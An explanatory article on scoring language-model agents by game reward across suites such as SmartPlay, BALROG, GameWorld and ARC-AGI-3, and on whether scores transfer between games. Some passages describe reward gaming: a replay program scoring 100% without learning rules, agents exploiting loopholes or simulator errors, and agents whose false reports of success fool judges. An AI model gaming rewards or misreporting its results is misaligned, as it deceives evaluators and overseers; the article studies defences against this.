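# Testing language-model agents across many games by the reward they earn

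## How an agent is tested in a set of games

A language-model agent is a large language model together with the prompt and software that let it observe an environment and act in it. Researchers can test how well an agent acts, rather than how well it answers questions, by having it play a game and counting the reward it earns. In this method, called reward-grounded evaluation, the score comes from what the environment records, not from the opinion of a person or another model. Many researchers use a game suite, a set of different games run through one interface and reported together. Whether the extra games are worth running depends on how much researchers can learn about an agent's play in one game from its score in another.

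### One step of play

The two-armed bandit is one of the simplest games in which an agent still has something to learn. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) includes a version for language models in which the agent faces two slot machines, each with a fixed probability p of paying off that the agent never sees. A pull brings a reward of +r if the machine pays off and −r if it does not, so on average a pull is worth pr − (1 − p)r, or (2p − 1)r. Suppose that r is one point for both machines, and that one pays off 70% of the time and the other 40%. A pull is then worth 0.4 points on average on the better machine and −0.2 on the worse one. Over the game's 50 pulls, a player who knew the better machine from the start would expect 20 points, and a player who alternated would expect 5. The agent has to find out which machine is better without wasting too many pulls on the other.

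Before each pull, the software assembles a prompt. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested small and mid-sized open models on four of the SmartPlay games. Its prompt contains the game's manual, the objective, the history of play so far, the current observation and the list of legal actions. For the bandit, the manual is two sentences stating that there are two slot machines and that the goal is to earn the most from them. The model replies in text, the software reads an action out of the reply, and the game returns a new state and a reward. The software adds these to the history and repeats the process. The model's weights never change, so the agent learns about the machines only by reading its own history in the prompt.

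An agent does not always read its prompt well. In one game that Wong and colleagues print, Llama3-8B, prompted to reflect on its play, alternated between machine 1 and machine 2 and earned −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. After four pulls, the prompt contained two losses from machine 1 and two wins from machine 2, but the model chose machine 1 again. Four pulls prove little about the odds, but the only reason to choose machine 1 at that point was to learn more about it.

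One play of a game from start to end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of T steps:

R = r1 + r2 + ... + rT

In the five pulls above, the return so far is −1. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give a more general form of the return, which multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below one so that the sum stays finite in a task that never ends. The discount is unnecessary in a game of 50 pulls. They also distinguish the state of an environment from the observation the agent receives. In the bandit, the payoff probabilities are part of the state, but the agent observes only a win or a loss. No single observation reveals the better machine, so the prompt has to include the history.

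A bad player can score well in one episode by luck, so one episode is rarely enough. Wu and colleagues recommend 20 episodes for the bandit. A run is one repetition of a whole experimental condition, and its result is usually an average over several episodes. Wong and colleagues made three runs for each combination of model, game and prompting method.

The prompting strategy, a fixed way of instructing the model to think before it acts, can change while the model stays the same. Wu and colleagues first ask the model to reason step by step about its next action, then ask it to pick one from the list. Wong and colleagues add further calls in which the model comments on the moves so far, revises a set of rules of thumb between episodes, or simulates play up to three steps ahead.

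The harness is all the software around the model, including prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It does little in a bandit, which waits for each choice, but it affects the results a good deal in an arcade game, which normally keeps running while the model decides. In *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the harness pauses each game every second and prompts the model for five lists of actions, one for each fifth of the next second. The model also keeps a scratchpad, which the harness includes in the next prompt. In *DiG-bench* (2026), the prompt adds the level, the lives left and the steps remaining, so that agents receive the same information as human players. A score therefore measures the model, prompting strategy and harness together, and two models can be compared fairly only if the other parts stay the same.

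### Why researchers use games

Games have explicit rules that a program enforces, so a model cannot get an illegal move accepted by arguing for it. Wu and colleagues contrast this with tests of conversation, in which a person or a stronger model judges which of two replies is better. For the strongest models, it is hard to find a judge who can do this reliably.

A game can also be restarted as often as the budget allows, and many games generate a new world each time, so a model gains less from having met the game in its training text. Results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three rods, give some support for this. All the models that Wu and colleagues tested could give the solution from the standard starting position, but most went wrong after a few moves, once disks stood on all three rods. Wu and colleagues suspect that such positions rarely occur in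 training text, though they did not check.

Scoring agents automatically by reward requires a usable score for every game, which someone has to find or write. This is partly why reward-based suites are smaller than *PlaySuite* (2026), which gathers 5,734 open-source games. *PlaySuite* names the lack of a standard reward signal as a key difficulty, and its main measure is a graded judgement of progress, which does not translate into a share of the game completed.

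Finally, people can play the same games to provide a baseline for the agents' scores, but what "human level" means depends on who plays. The human baseline in SmartPlay comes from three players who knew the games and the interface very well, some of whom had helped write the paper. Ying and colleagues instead recruited 106 members of the public and gave each of them a single two-minute session per game.

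### SmartPlay

SmartPlay has six games that share one interface. The agent receives observations and manuals as text and chooses from a fixed list of actions. If a game has pictures, software turns them into sentences such as "airplane 7 steps to your south".

| Game | What the agent has to do | Actions | Longest episode (steps) | Past steps in the prompt | Recommended episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
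| Bandits | Find and use the better of two slot machines | 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Rock Paper Scissors | Exploit an opponent with hidden, fixed habits | 3 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move three disks to the last rod, never a larger one onto a smaller | 6 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Messenger | Fetch a message and bring it to a goal while avoiding an enemy | 5 | 4 to 128 | 2 | 100 |
| Crafter | Survive in a two-dimensional world and unlock 22 achievements | 17 | 10,000 | 5 | 10 |
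| Minecraft | Find a given kind of landscape in a three-dimensional world | 4 | 200 | 2 | 20 |

The games vary in length and in what they require of the agent. Hanoi involves no chance, and a perfect player finishes the three-disk version in seven moves. Messenger is largely a reading test. An object described as a plane in the manual may be listed as an airplane in the observation, and the agent has to work out from such descriptions which object is the enemy. Crafter's manual leaves out facts that the agent needs, such as that a crafting table takes two pieces of wood, so the agent has to learn this by trying with one piece and failing. Each game also has its own kind of score, which need not be the return. For the bandit, the score is the number of pulls on the better machine.

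Wu and colleagues rate how much each game requires each of nine abilities. The scale runs from 1, for little or none, to 3 or 4, depending on the ability.

| Ability | Bandits | Rock Paper Scissors | Hanoi | Messenger | Crafter | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text understanding (1–4) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Instruction following (1–3) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
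| Planning (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Generalisation (1–3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding the odds (1–3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from interactions (1–4) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error handling (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The degrees are based on features of the games, such as the number of rules or the number of steps that a plan needs, not on measurements of what players find hard. Some are debatable. Hanoi gets the top degree for planning, which the definition reserves for games with several objectives at once, but its manual sets only one. Reasoning and planning also have the same degree as each other in all six games, so these games cannot distinguish poor reasoning from poor planning. The degrees are more useful for contrasting games. For example, Bandits is nearly all chance, while Hanoi is nearly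 all planning. Crafter has the highest or joint highest degree for seven of the nine abilities, so a low score there is hard to interpret because a weakness in almost any ability could have caused it.

### From General Game Playing to language-model suites

Researchers wanted to test programs on many games before language models existed. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers, because its programmers had done most of the thinking about chess in advance. The General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, prevented programmers from preparing for a particular game by giving each program the rules, written in formal logic, only when a match began. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe the goal as a system that learns to play a wide variety of games skilfully from their rules alone. Bellemare, Naddaf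 and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, did not give their agents the rules at all. The agents played games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, and mostly had only the screen as input, with 18 joystick actions to choose from and the change in the game's score as their reward. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied, interesting and made by outsiders, so that no experimenter could shape the test to suit a method. They tuned their methods on five games, then tested them on fifty others. One learning method did reasonably well on the first five but much worse on the rest, and none did well on every game. The suite became a standard test, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) counts among its successes the Deep Q-Network, the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

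A language-model agent can bring the same trained weights to every game and read the rules in ordinary English. In General Game Playing, the reasoning program stayed the same across games, while in the Atari work it was typically the learning procedure, which started over on each game. This difference affects what a good result means, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, treat strong play within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. *BALROG* (2024) appeared a year after SmartPlay and has six environments, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists from easy to hard, from BabyAI to the dungeon game NetHack. AI GameStore has 100 games, which a language model rebuilt from popular titles on the Apple App Store and Steam, with people correcting the results. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning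 Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, returned to the older tradition by giving four language models General Game Playing games and asking them to work out legal moves and future states. Three of the four generally did well, but did less well the further ahead they had to look.

### What is in dispute

All these suites rest on the claim that success in one domain may not reveal general capability, the ability to do well across many different tasks, including new ones. Bellemare and colleagues called testing for general capability on a handful of benchmark problems flawed "by definition", and Ying and colleagues argue that even large collections of conventional tests are a poor guide to open-ended competence. Both groups were introducing a new suite at the time. The claim is plausible but empirical, and it could turn out to be false or true only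 of some games.

A single game is not enough to compare agents if their order changes between games, for example if one agent beats another at the bandit game and loses to it at Hanoi, by margins larger than the spread between repeated runs. Differences in difficulty do not show that the order changes. In *BALROG*, the models of 2024 played the easier games decently and were very far from solving NetHack, but the same model could still have come first in every game. The same test applies to prompting strategies. If planning ahead helps in one game and hurts in the next, or if a small change to a game's rules or rewards changes which strategy comes out best, then a result from a single game depends as much on the game as on the agent.

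The claim would be weaker if agents ranked in roughly the same order in every game, because one well-chosen game could then replace a suite at a fraction of the price. It would also be weaker if training on one game improved performance on others, and the evidence here is mixed. A correlation analysis of 13 models in *lmgame-Bench*, a 2025 suite of platform, puzzle and narrative games, indicated that each game draws on its own blend of abilities. Yet training a model on just one of the games also improved its performance on games it had not seen and on planning tasks outside the suite. The two findings are compatible, since games can share enough for practice in one to help in another and still differ too much for a score in one to predict a score in the other.

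## How a game turns play into a score

Researchers need a score for each playthrough of each game before they can check whether agents rank in the same order in every game. They can score the same playthrough in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two agents ranks higher.

In a reward-grounded evaluation, a program calculates the score from the state of the game. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris and Minesweeper. They added code that exposes each game's internal variables, such as the level, the player's coordinates and the lives left, and chose 233 of them by hand, about seven per game. After every action, an evaluator reads the variables relevant to the task, so it doesn't have to interpret the screen, and an agent can't raise its score by wrongly reporting success. Researchers still have to judge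 which variables to use and what values count as success.

### Reward, completion and score

Wu and colleagues define three measures for SmartPlay. Reward is what the game gives the agent, and they kept the existing definitions for games that researchers had already used to train learning programs. Completion rate is the share of plays in which the agent reaches the goal, and it applies only to Hanoi, Messenger and Minecraft. Score is a summary they chose separately for each game. In Rock Paper Scissors and the bandit game, it is the number of times the agent makes the best choice. In Hanoi it is the number of disks on the last rod, in Crafter it is the number of achievements, and in Messenger it is the reward.

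The bandit shows why reward and score can differ. With the two machines from the earlier example, the return of a player who always pulls the better one has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. A player who alternates expects 15 points fewer but would still finish ahead about 4% of the time. The score removes this luck, because it is 50 for the first player and 25 for the second whatever rewards the machines give. However, it also penalises sensible experiments, because every pull on the worse machine lowers it by a point. Researchers must also know the best choice to calculate the score. They know it in a bandit because they set the odds, but nobody knows the best move at each step of Crafter.

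Partial credit can mislead too. In the seven-move solution to Hanoi, the number of disks on the last rod after each move is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. An agent that stops after the first three correct moves scores 0, while an agent that makes only the first move scores 1.

### Milestones and progress

*BALROG* scores all six of its environments from 0 to 100. In each play of BabyAI, Baba Is AI or MiniHack, the agent earns 100 if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. TextWorld, Crafter and NetHack give partial credit. In Crafter, for example, the score is the percentage of 22 milestones that the agent reaches, such as collecting coal or making a stone pickaxe.

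NetHack needed a measure of its own. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so a completion rate would be zero for every model. The game does keep points, which players earn by killing monsters, identifying objects, eating and collecting gold. But people have won with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so the points are a poor guide to how close a player is to winning. *BALROG* instead uses records of games that people played. For each level of the dungeon, the records give the share of players who went on to win after getting that far. They give a second share for each experience level, which measures how strong the character has become. The agent's progress is the higher of the two:

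progress = max(p_dungeon(d), p_experience(x))

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached and x is its highest experience level. The first level of each counts as 0%, and winning the game counts as 100%. On this measure the best model of 2024, o1-preview, averaged 1.5%.

These percentages are people's chances of winning, not the agent's. An agent that hurries downstairs with a weak character gets the same credit for depth as one that prepared for what it would meet there. Depth is also an uneven guide to progress because players backtrack and explore side branches. Still, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) relies mainly on this measure to track progress in NetHack, and also reports the game's own points.

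Built-in points were a similar problem in text adventures. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 games from Infocom, which pioneered the genre in the 1980s. These games often award points for exploring, or to encourage people to play again, rather than for advancing the main story. The paper therefore labelled checkpoints that a player has to pass to finish each game, and measured the highest percentage of them that the agent had completed at any point in 500 steps. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 37.8%, or 70.0% when the prompt included the games' official hint booklets. The paper also kept a separate total for harmful actions, which revealed a difference between two models with almost the same progress. Grok 4 reached 31.2% with a harm total of 30.4, while o3 reached 30.9% with a harm total of 18.7.

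Milestones work best when every player has to take the same route. *VideoGameBench* (2025) takes its checkpoints from videos of people playing games from start to finish, which is reasonable because all its games follow a fixed path. In a game with several routes, the same method would give too low a score to an agent that took a different route from the one in the video.

### Progress without completion in GameWorld

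Ouyang and colleagues measured completion and progress on the same plays. Their suite has 170 tasks, five for each game, and each task allows 100 actions. They tested 13 models. Some controlled the mouse and keyboard directly, some used named actions such as "jump", and some were tested both ways, which made 18 configurations. The game paused while the model decided, so models were not penalized for being slow.

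Each task has a starting value b and a target value t for some quantity in the game, such as coins collected. If q is the highest value that the agent reaches, then

progress = (q − b) / (t − b)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose that the task is to collect ten coins. An agent collects six, loses all its lives, starts again and collects three. Its progress is 60%, because the best value survives a restart, and its completion is 0. Progress therefore measures the agent's best attempt within the budget, not its usual one.

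The table gives results for the configurations with the highest and lowest overall progress and for two human players. In runner games, a character moves forward and the player has to dodge obstacles.

| Player | Completion, all games | Progress, all games | Completion, runner games | Progress, runner games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 21.2% | 41.9% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 27.5% | 51.1% |
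| Novice person | 55.3% | 64.1% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Expert person | 77.1% | 82.6% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The best agent did about two-thirds as well as the novice on progress, but less than two-fifths as well on completion. The progress scores show that the agents understood much of what to do, while completion is closer to what matters to someone who needs the task finished. The human figures are only a rough guide, since each comes from one postgraduate student in computer science.

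Scoring agents by progress or by task completion made little difference to their overall order, but it did change the order of some pairs within a type of game. In arcade games played by mouse and keyboard, UI-TARS-1.5-7B made more progress than Claude-Sonnet-4.6 (31.4% to 27.2%) but completed fewer tasks (5.7% to 8.6%), a difference of one task out of 35. Progress is the finer measure and was also steadier across repeated runs. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole suite ten times with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on mouse and keyboard, completion averaged 12.7% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and progress averaged 30.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so completion varied more than twice as much relative to its average.

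### Efficiency relative to people

An agent may finish a game only after a great deal of wasted effort, which neither completion nor progress records. The 135 games of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. The scoring method, Relative Human Action Efficiency, counts how many actions this takes. If the agent completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h actions, then

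level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on. This score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, so very efficient play on early levels cannot make up for an unfinished level. The final result is the average score over all games.

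The real games have at least six levels, but an invented game with five is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped, from 1.56) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

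The weighted scores add up to 4.9 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores about 33%. The limit for completing four levels is 10/15, or 67%, so it has no effect here. The same agent would have scored 80% on a simple count of levels and 0 on a completion rate.

The formula above follows ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the same formula. The version printed in the paper that introduced the games applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score as high as 1.32.

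Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions. Without it, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the full score, which *ARC-AGI-3* treats as too generous to separate near-human play from much worse play. The weights reduce the influence of the first levels, which are tutorials that an agent may pass by chance. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score. The leaderboard shows the cost of a run on a separate axis.

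The meaning of 100% depends on the human baseline. ARC Prize tested members of the public who had never seen the games. For each level, it ranked only those who completed it by their number of actions and used the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two. In one public game, only 2 of 14 people reached the end, so the baseline for the last level is the higher of their two counts. An agent at 100% therefore matches a typical successful player, who may be well above a typical person. *Witness* (2026), a suite of puzzle games, uses the same formula but takes its baseline from successful plays by team members who had not seen the rules, so the same percentage can mean different things in the two suites.

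### Checks by code and judgements by models

When a game has no variables that a program can easily read, researchers can have a language model judge a video or text record of the play. The most informative comparisons between such judges and coded checks come from tests of agents that use websites and office software.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 runs by web agents with those of coded rules and 12 model judges. The rules erred mainly by missing successes. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes the rules marked, but the rules recognised only 55.9% of all successful runs. The model judges more often passed failed runs. Even the judge with the most reliable passes, based on GPT-4o, was right about only 69.8% of the runs it passed, though it recognised 83.1% of the successes.

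One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" exactly and failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. The judges tended to accept the agent's own account. An agent told to buy a box of cereal put it in the cart and stopped, and the judge recorded a purchase. These errors were large enough to affect rankings. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, but both automatic methods reversed the order. The rules gave GPT-4o 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%.

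Coded checks improve when researchers debug them. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a suite of tasks in desktop software, the final checks matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 runs (94%), and a model judge matched it on 95 (79%). The judge worked from screenshots, where a mistake such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell is easy to miss. Before repair, the checks agreed with people only about 85% of the time. In a separate trial of 450 simple tasks, the checking code was at fault in 76 cases, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of them. That procedure used a language model to find the disagreements, so the two methods can be used together. The suite also leaves out 17 tasks that code could not check reliably, such as those that depended on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joined the right boxes. Benchmarks that rely on code alone will tend to lack tasks of this kind.

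Judges can improve too. The judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, and it almost never passed a failed run. Of two earlier judges, one passed at least 45% of failed runs and the other at least 22%. Giving them the newer judge's language model helped only modestly. Most of the gain came from how the researchers organised the judging.

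A judge's success rate can also be misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge seemed to catch between 34% and 76%. But it saw the same text for the faulty and clean runs, so it could not have detected these faults, and it flagged clean runs just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of these types and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

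Games avoid some of the problems of web tasks because the program that runs the game already tracks whether a disk has moved or a character has died. Judges are more useful for games that researchers cannot easily instrument. For *PlaySuite*, six people labelled 60 videos of play, and the main judge matched their labels on 84.4% of yes-or-no milestones. On a five-level scale of progress, the judge was within one level of a person's rating 90.4% of the time, while two people's ratings were that close 93.0% of the time. This is a lenient test, but the similar rates suggest that part of the remaining disagreement comes from the difficulty of judging progress. *FlashAdventure* (2025) lets the judge continue the game from where the agent stopped and click around to check which milestones are complete. That judge did well on step-by-step milestones and less well on those that required counting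 several items.

### When the reward itself misleads

A correctly recorded reward can still be a bad measure of play. One reason is sparsity: reward arrives rarely, often only at the end. MiniHack, a set of short tasks built from NetHack, gives no reward for a near miss, and in *BALROG* no model solved MiniHack's box-pushing puzzles or quests. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 90 billion and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored 5%, or two wins in 40 plays. The tasks were too hard to show whether the three differ in ability. Partial credit, assigned after play, can separate such agents. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to the game itself, so it can also change how the agent plays.

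Luck affected scores in ARC-AGI-3, as it did in the bandit. In at least one level, an early choice made without the necessary information could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions. The original baseline was the second-best person on each level, so a single unlucky choice could dominate the result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would lower the overall score less. Together, these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

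An agent can earn a high score without playing as the designers intended. The ARC Prize Foundation showed this with its own games by releasing a program that replays recorded human moves. The program scores 100% on all 25 public games without working out any of their rules. The environment records every action correctly, so no check on the final state would reveal the problem.

The main remedy in *ARC-AGI-3* is to keep the other 110 games private and never report results from the public ones on the official leaderboard. This also limits the benefit of software tailored to the public games. The cap limits how much an agent can gain from a shortcut inside a level. If a person needs 20 actions and an agent finds a loophole that takes 2, the squared ratio is 100, but the agent gets only 1.15. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps and aimed to reject any level that random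 play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They exempted tutorials, and random play solves the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

SmartPlay uses a simpler protection in its two games of chance. Wu and colleagues shuffle the payoffs between the available actions, so a model that habitually chooses the first option gains no consistent advantage. Replaying moves would fail for the same reason. Neither remedy helps if the environment itself models the world incorrectly. Luo and colleagues note that when a simulator is learned from examples, an agent can exploit the simulator's mistakes and earn reward for something that would not work in the original game.

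## Whether success in one game predicts success elsewhere

Even when a program records the reward correctly and no agent finds a loophole, the score describes play in one game. Each game demands its own mix of abilities. By Wu and colleagues' ratings, the bandit requires a good grasp of the odds and almost no planning, while Hanoi requires the reverse. An agent may therefore score well because it is capable in general, or because its strengths happen to suit the game. It may also have met the game in its training text. A simple way to write this is

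score = λG + F + M + e

An agent's score in a game can be modeled as the sum of four parts: its general capability, weighted by how strongly the game depends on it; how well its particular strengths fit the game; the help it gets from having met the game in training; and luck. Running more episodes averages out the luck but cannot separate the other three parts. In another game, the agent's general capability stays the same while its fit and the help from training change, so an agent with less general capability can overtake one with more.

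*lmgame-Bench* tested whether familiarity with a game was linked to higher scores, using Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose script is widely available online. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations of two cases from memory. Models whose text was closer to the real script tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers then replaced the characters' names, paraphrased the clues and told the models to reason from the evidence. Among six models, the correlation was 0.87 before these changes and 0.62 after them. The lower figure is not statistically significant, but with only six models even a fairly strong correlation can miss significance, so memory may still have helped.

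### Legg and Hutter's measure

If one game is too narrow, the opposite extreme is to count them all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their measure adds up its reward over every environment that a computer could run:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
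|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of play |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
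| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's intelligence |

The limit on total reward keeps the sum finite without a discount factor. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid a fixed discount because it builds in a preference for early reward. In their example, one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The steady agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. So the length of a test can change which agent ranks higher, even in a single game.

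The weights matter at least as much. They express Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, by making simple environments count most. Suppose that only three environments existed:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

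Agent A scores higher than agent B, 0.122 to 0.105, although B does much better in two of the three environments. If the environments were weighted equally, B would win with an average of 0.77 to A's 0.43. Program length also depends on the programming language. In a language where environment 1 took 5 bits and environment 2 took 3, B would win by 0.142 to 0.056 under Legg and Hutter's rule.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The measure defines intelligence but can't be run as a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. A real suite has to use a short list of games, and choosing those games also means choosing how to weight them. *BALROG* weights its six games equally and gives no weight to any others, while AI GameStore favours games that people already like to play.

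### Changes of order in BALROG

*BALROG*'s 2024 results show how much the choice of games can matter. The table gives average scores for seven of the models, playing from text alone. BabyAI consists of simple errands in a grid of rooms, TextWorld is a set of text adventures, and in Baba Is AI the player changes the rules of a puzzle by pushing words around.

| Model | BabyAI | Crafter | TextWorld | Baba Is AI | MiniHack |
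|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 33.1 | 39.3 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 32.7 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.2 | 31.2 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 | 31.7 | 11.2 | 43.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 | 30.2 | 0 (blocked) | 32.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.0 | 26.4 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 5.0 |

Llama 3.2 90B beat GPT-4o by 10 points in Baba Is AI and lost to it by 28 in TextWorld. The TextWorld gap is far larger than chance would explain. The Baba Is AI gap is about twice its standard error, which would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if the pair had been chosen in advance. But the 12 models in the full results make 66 pairs, and some of those will show gaps this large by chance. Gemini scored zero in TextWorld because Google's interface flagged the game's harmless text as unsafe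 and often returned no reply, so that score doesn't measure its ability.

Much of the overall ranking also depends on TextWorld. Over all six games, including NetHack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6 and GPT-4o 32.3, with the two large Llama models about five points behind. Without TextWorld, the four models' averages are within half a point of each other, and GPT-4o comes first.

Models nevertheless rank in a similar order in most pairs of games. A rank correlation is 1 if the order is the same in both games, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The next table shows rank correlations calculated from *BALROG*'s published scores for the four games where scores vary enough to compare. Comparisons with TextWorld leave out the two Gemini models. The paper also lists which of six skills each game requires, including exploration, managing resources and long-term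 planning. The middle column counts the skills that only one game in the pair requires.

| Pair of games | Skills that differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI and Crafter | 2 | 0.89 |
| BabyAI and TextWorld | 1 | 0.83 |
| Crafter and TextWorld | 1 | 0.79 |
| Crafter and Baba Is AI | 3 | 0.73 |
| BabyAI and Baba Is AI | 3 | 0.69 |
| TextWorld and Baba Is AI | 4 | 0.32 |

Scores seem to correlate more strongly between games that require similar skills, as the argument against single games implies. This is only suggestive, because there are six pairs of games and at most 12 models, many from the same families. A single model can also change the correlations a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku came third in TextWorld and last in Baba Is AI, and without it the lowest correlation would be 0.60.

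These scores are now out of date. No 2024 model scored above 15% on MiniHack from text. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) reports 65% for GPT-6-Astra with the original text interface and 85% with the game redrawn in the paper's own symbols. A game that was too hard to separate most models in 2024 can therefore become useful for comparing models two years later, while BabyAI may become too easy.

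### Separating abilities in Agentick

*BALROG* took games that already existed and listed their skills afterwards. Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, started from the abilities. The suite, released in May 2026, has 37 small grid-based tasks in six groups. Each task has four levels of difficulty, and a program generates a new layout for every play. To make the tasks comparable, each score measures how far the agent gets from random play towards a reference program written to solve that task:

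score = (agent's return − random return) / (reference return − random return)

An agent that plays at random scores 0, and one that matches the reference program scores 1. The suite averages these scores within each group, so an agent can have six results instead of one.

| Group | Tasks | Example | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 8 | Find a way through a maze | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 0.568 |
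| Planning | 9 | Push boxes onto targets | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 0.557 |
| Reasoning | 8 | Colour a network so that no neighbours match | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 |
| Memory | 4 | Repeat a sequence of positions | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 0.413 |
| Generalisation | 3 | Work out a rule from a few examples | GPT-5 mini | 0.437 |
| Multi-agent | 5 | Herd sheep into a pen | PPO | 0.432 |

The best agent varies by group, and the agents succeed for different reasons. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 250,000 moves by the reference programs. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, learned from the screen by trial and error, with a separate network for each task and difficulty. GPT-5 mini had no practice. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 0.228 overall even when prompted to reason, behind GPT-5 mini's 0.309. Afterwards it scored 0.447. Its lead in four groups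 is therefore due in large part to practice on the same tasks, which is the M in the formula above and not a sign of greater general capability.

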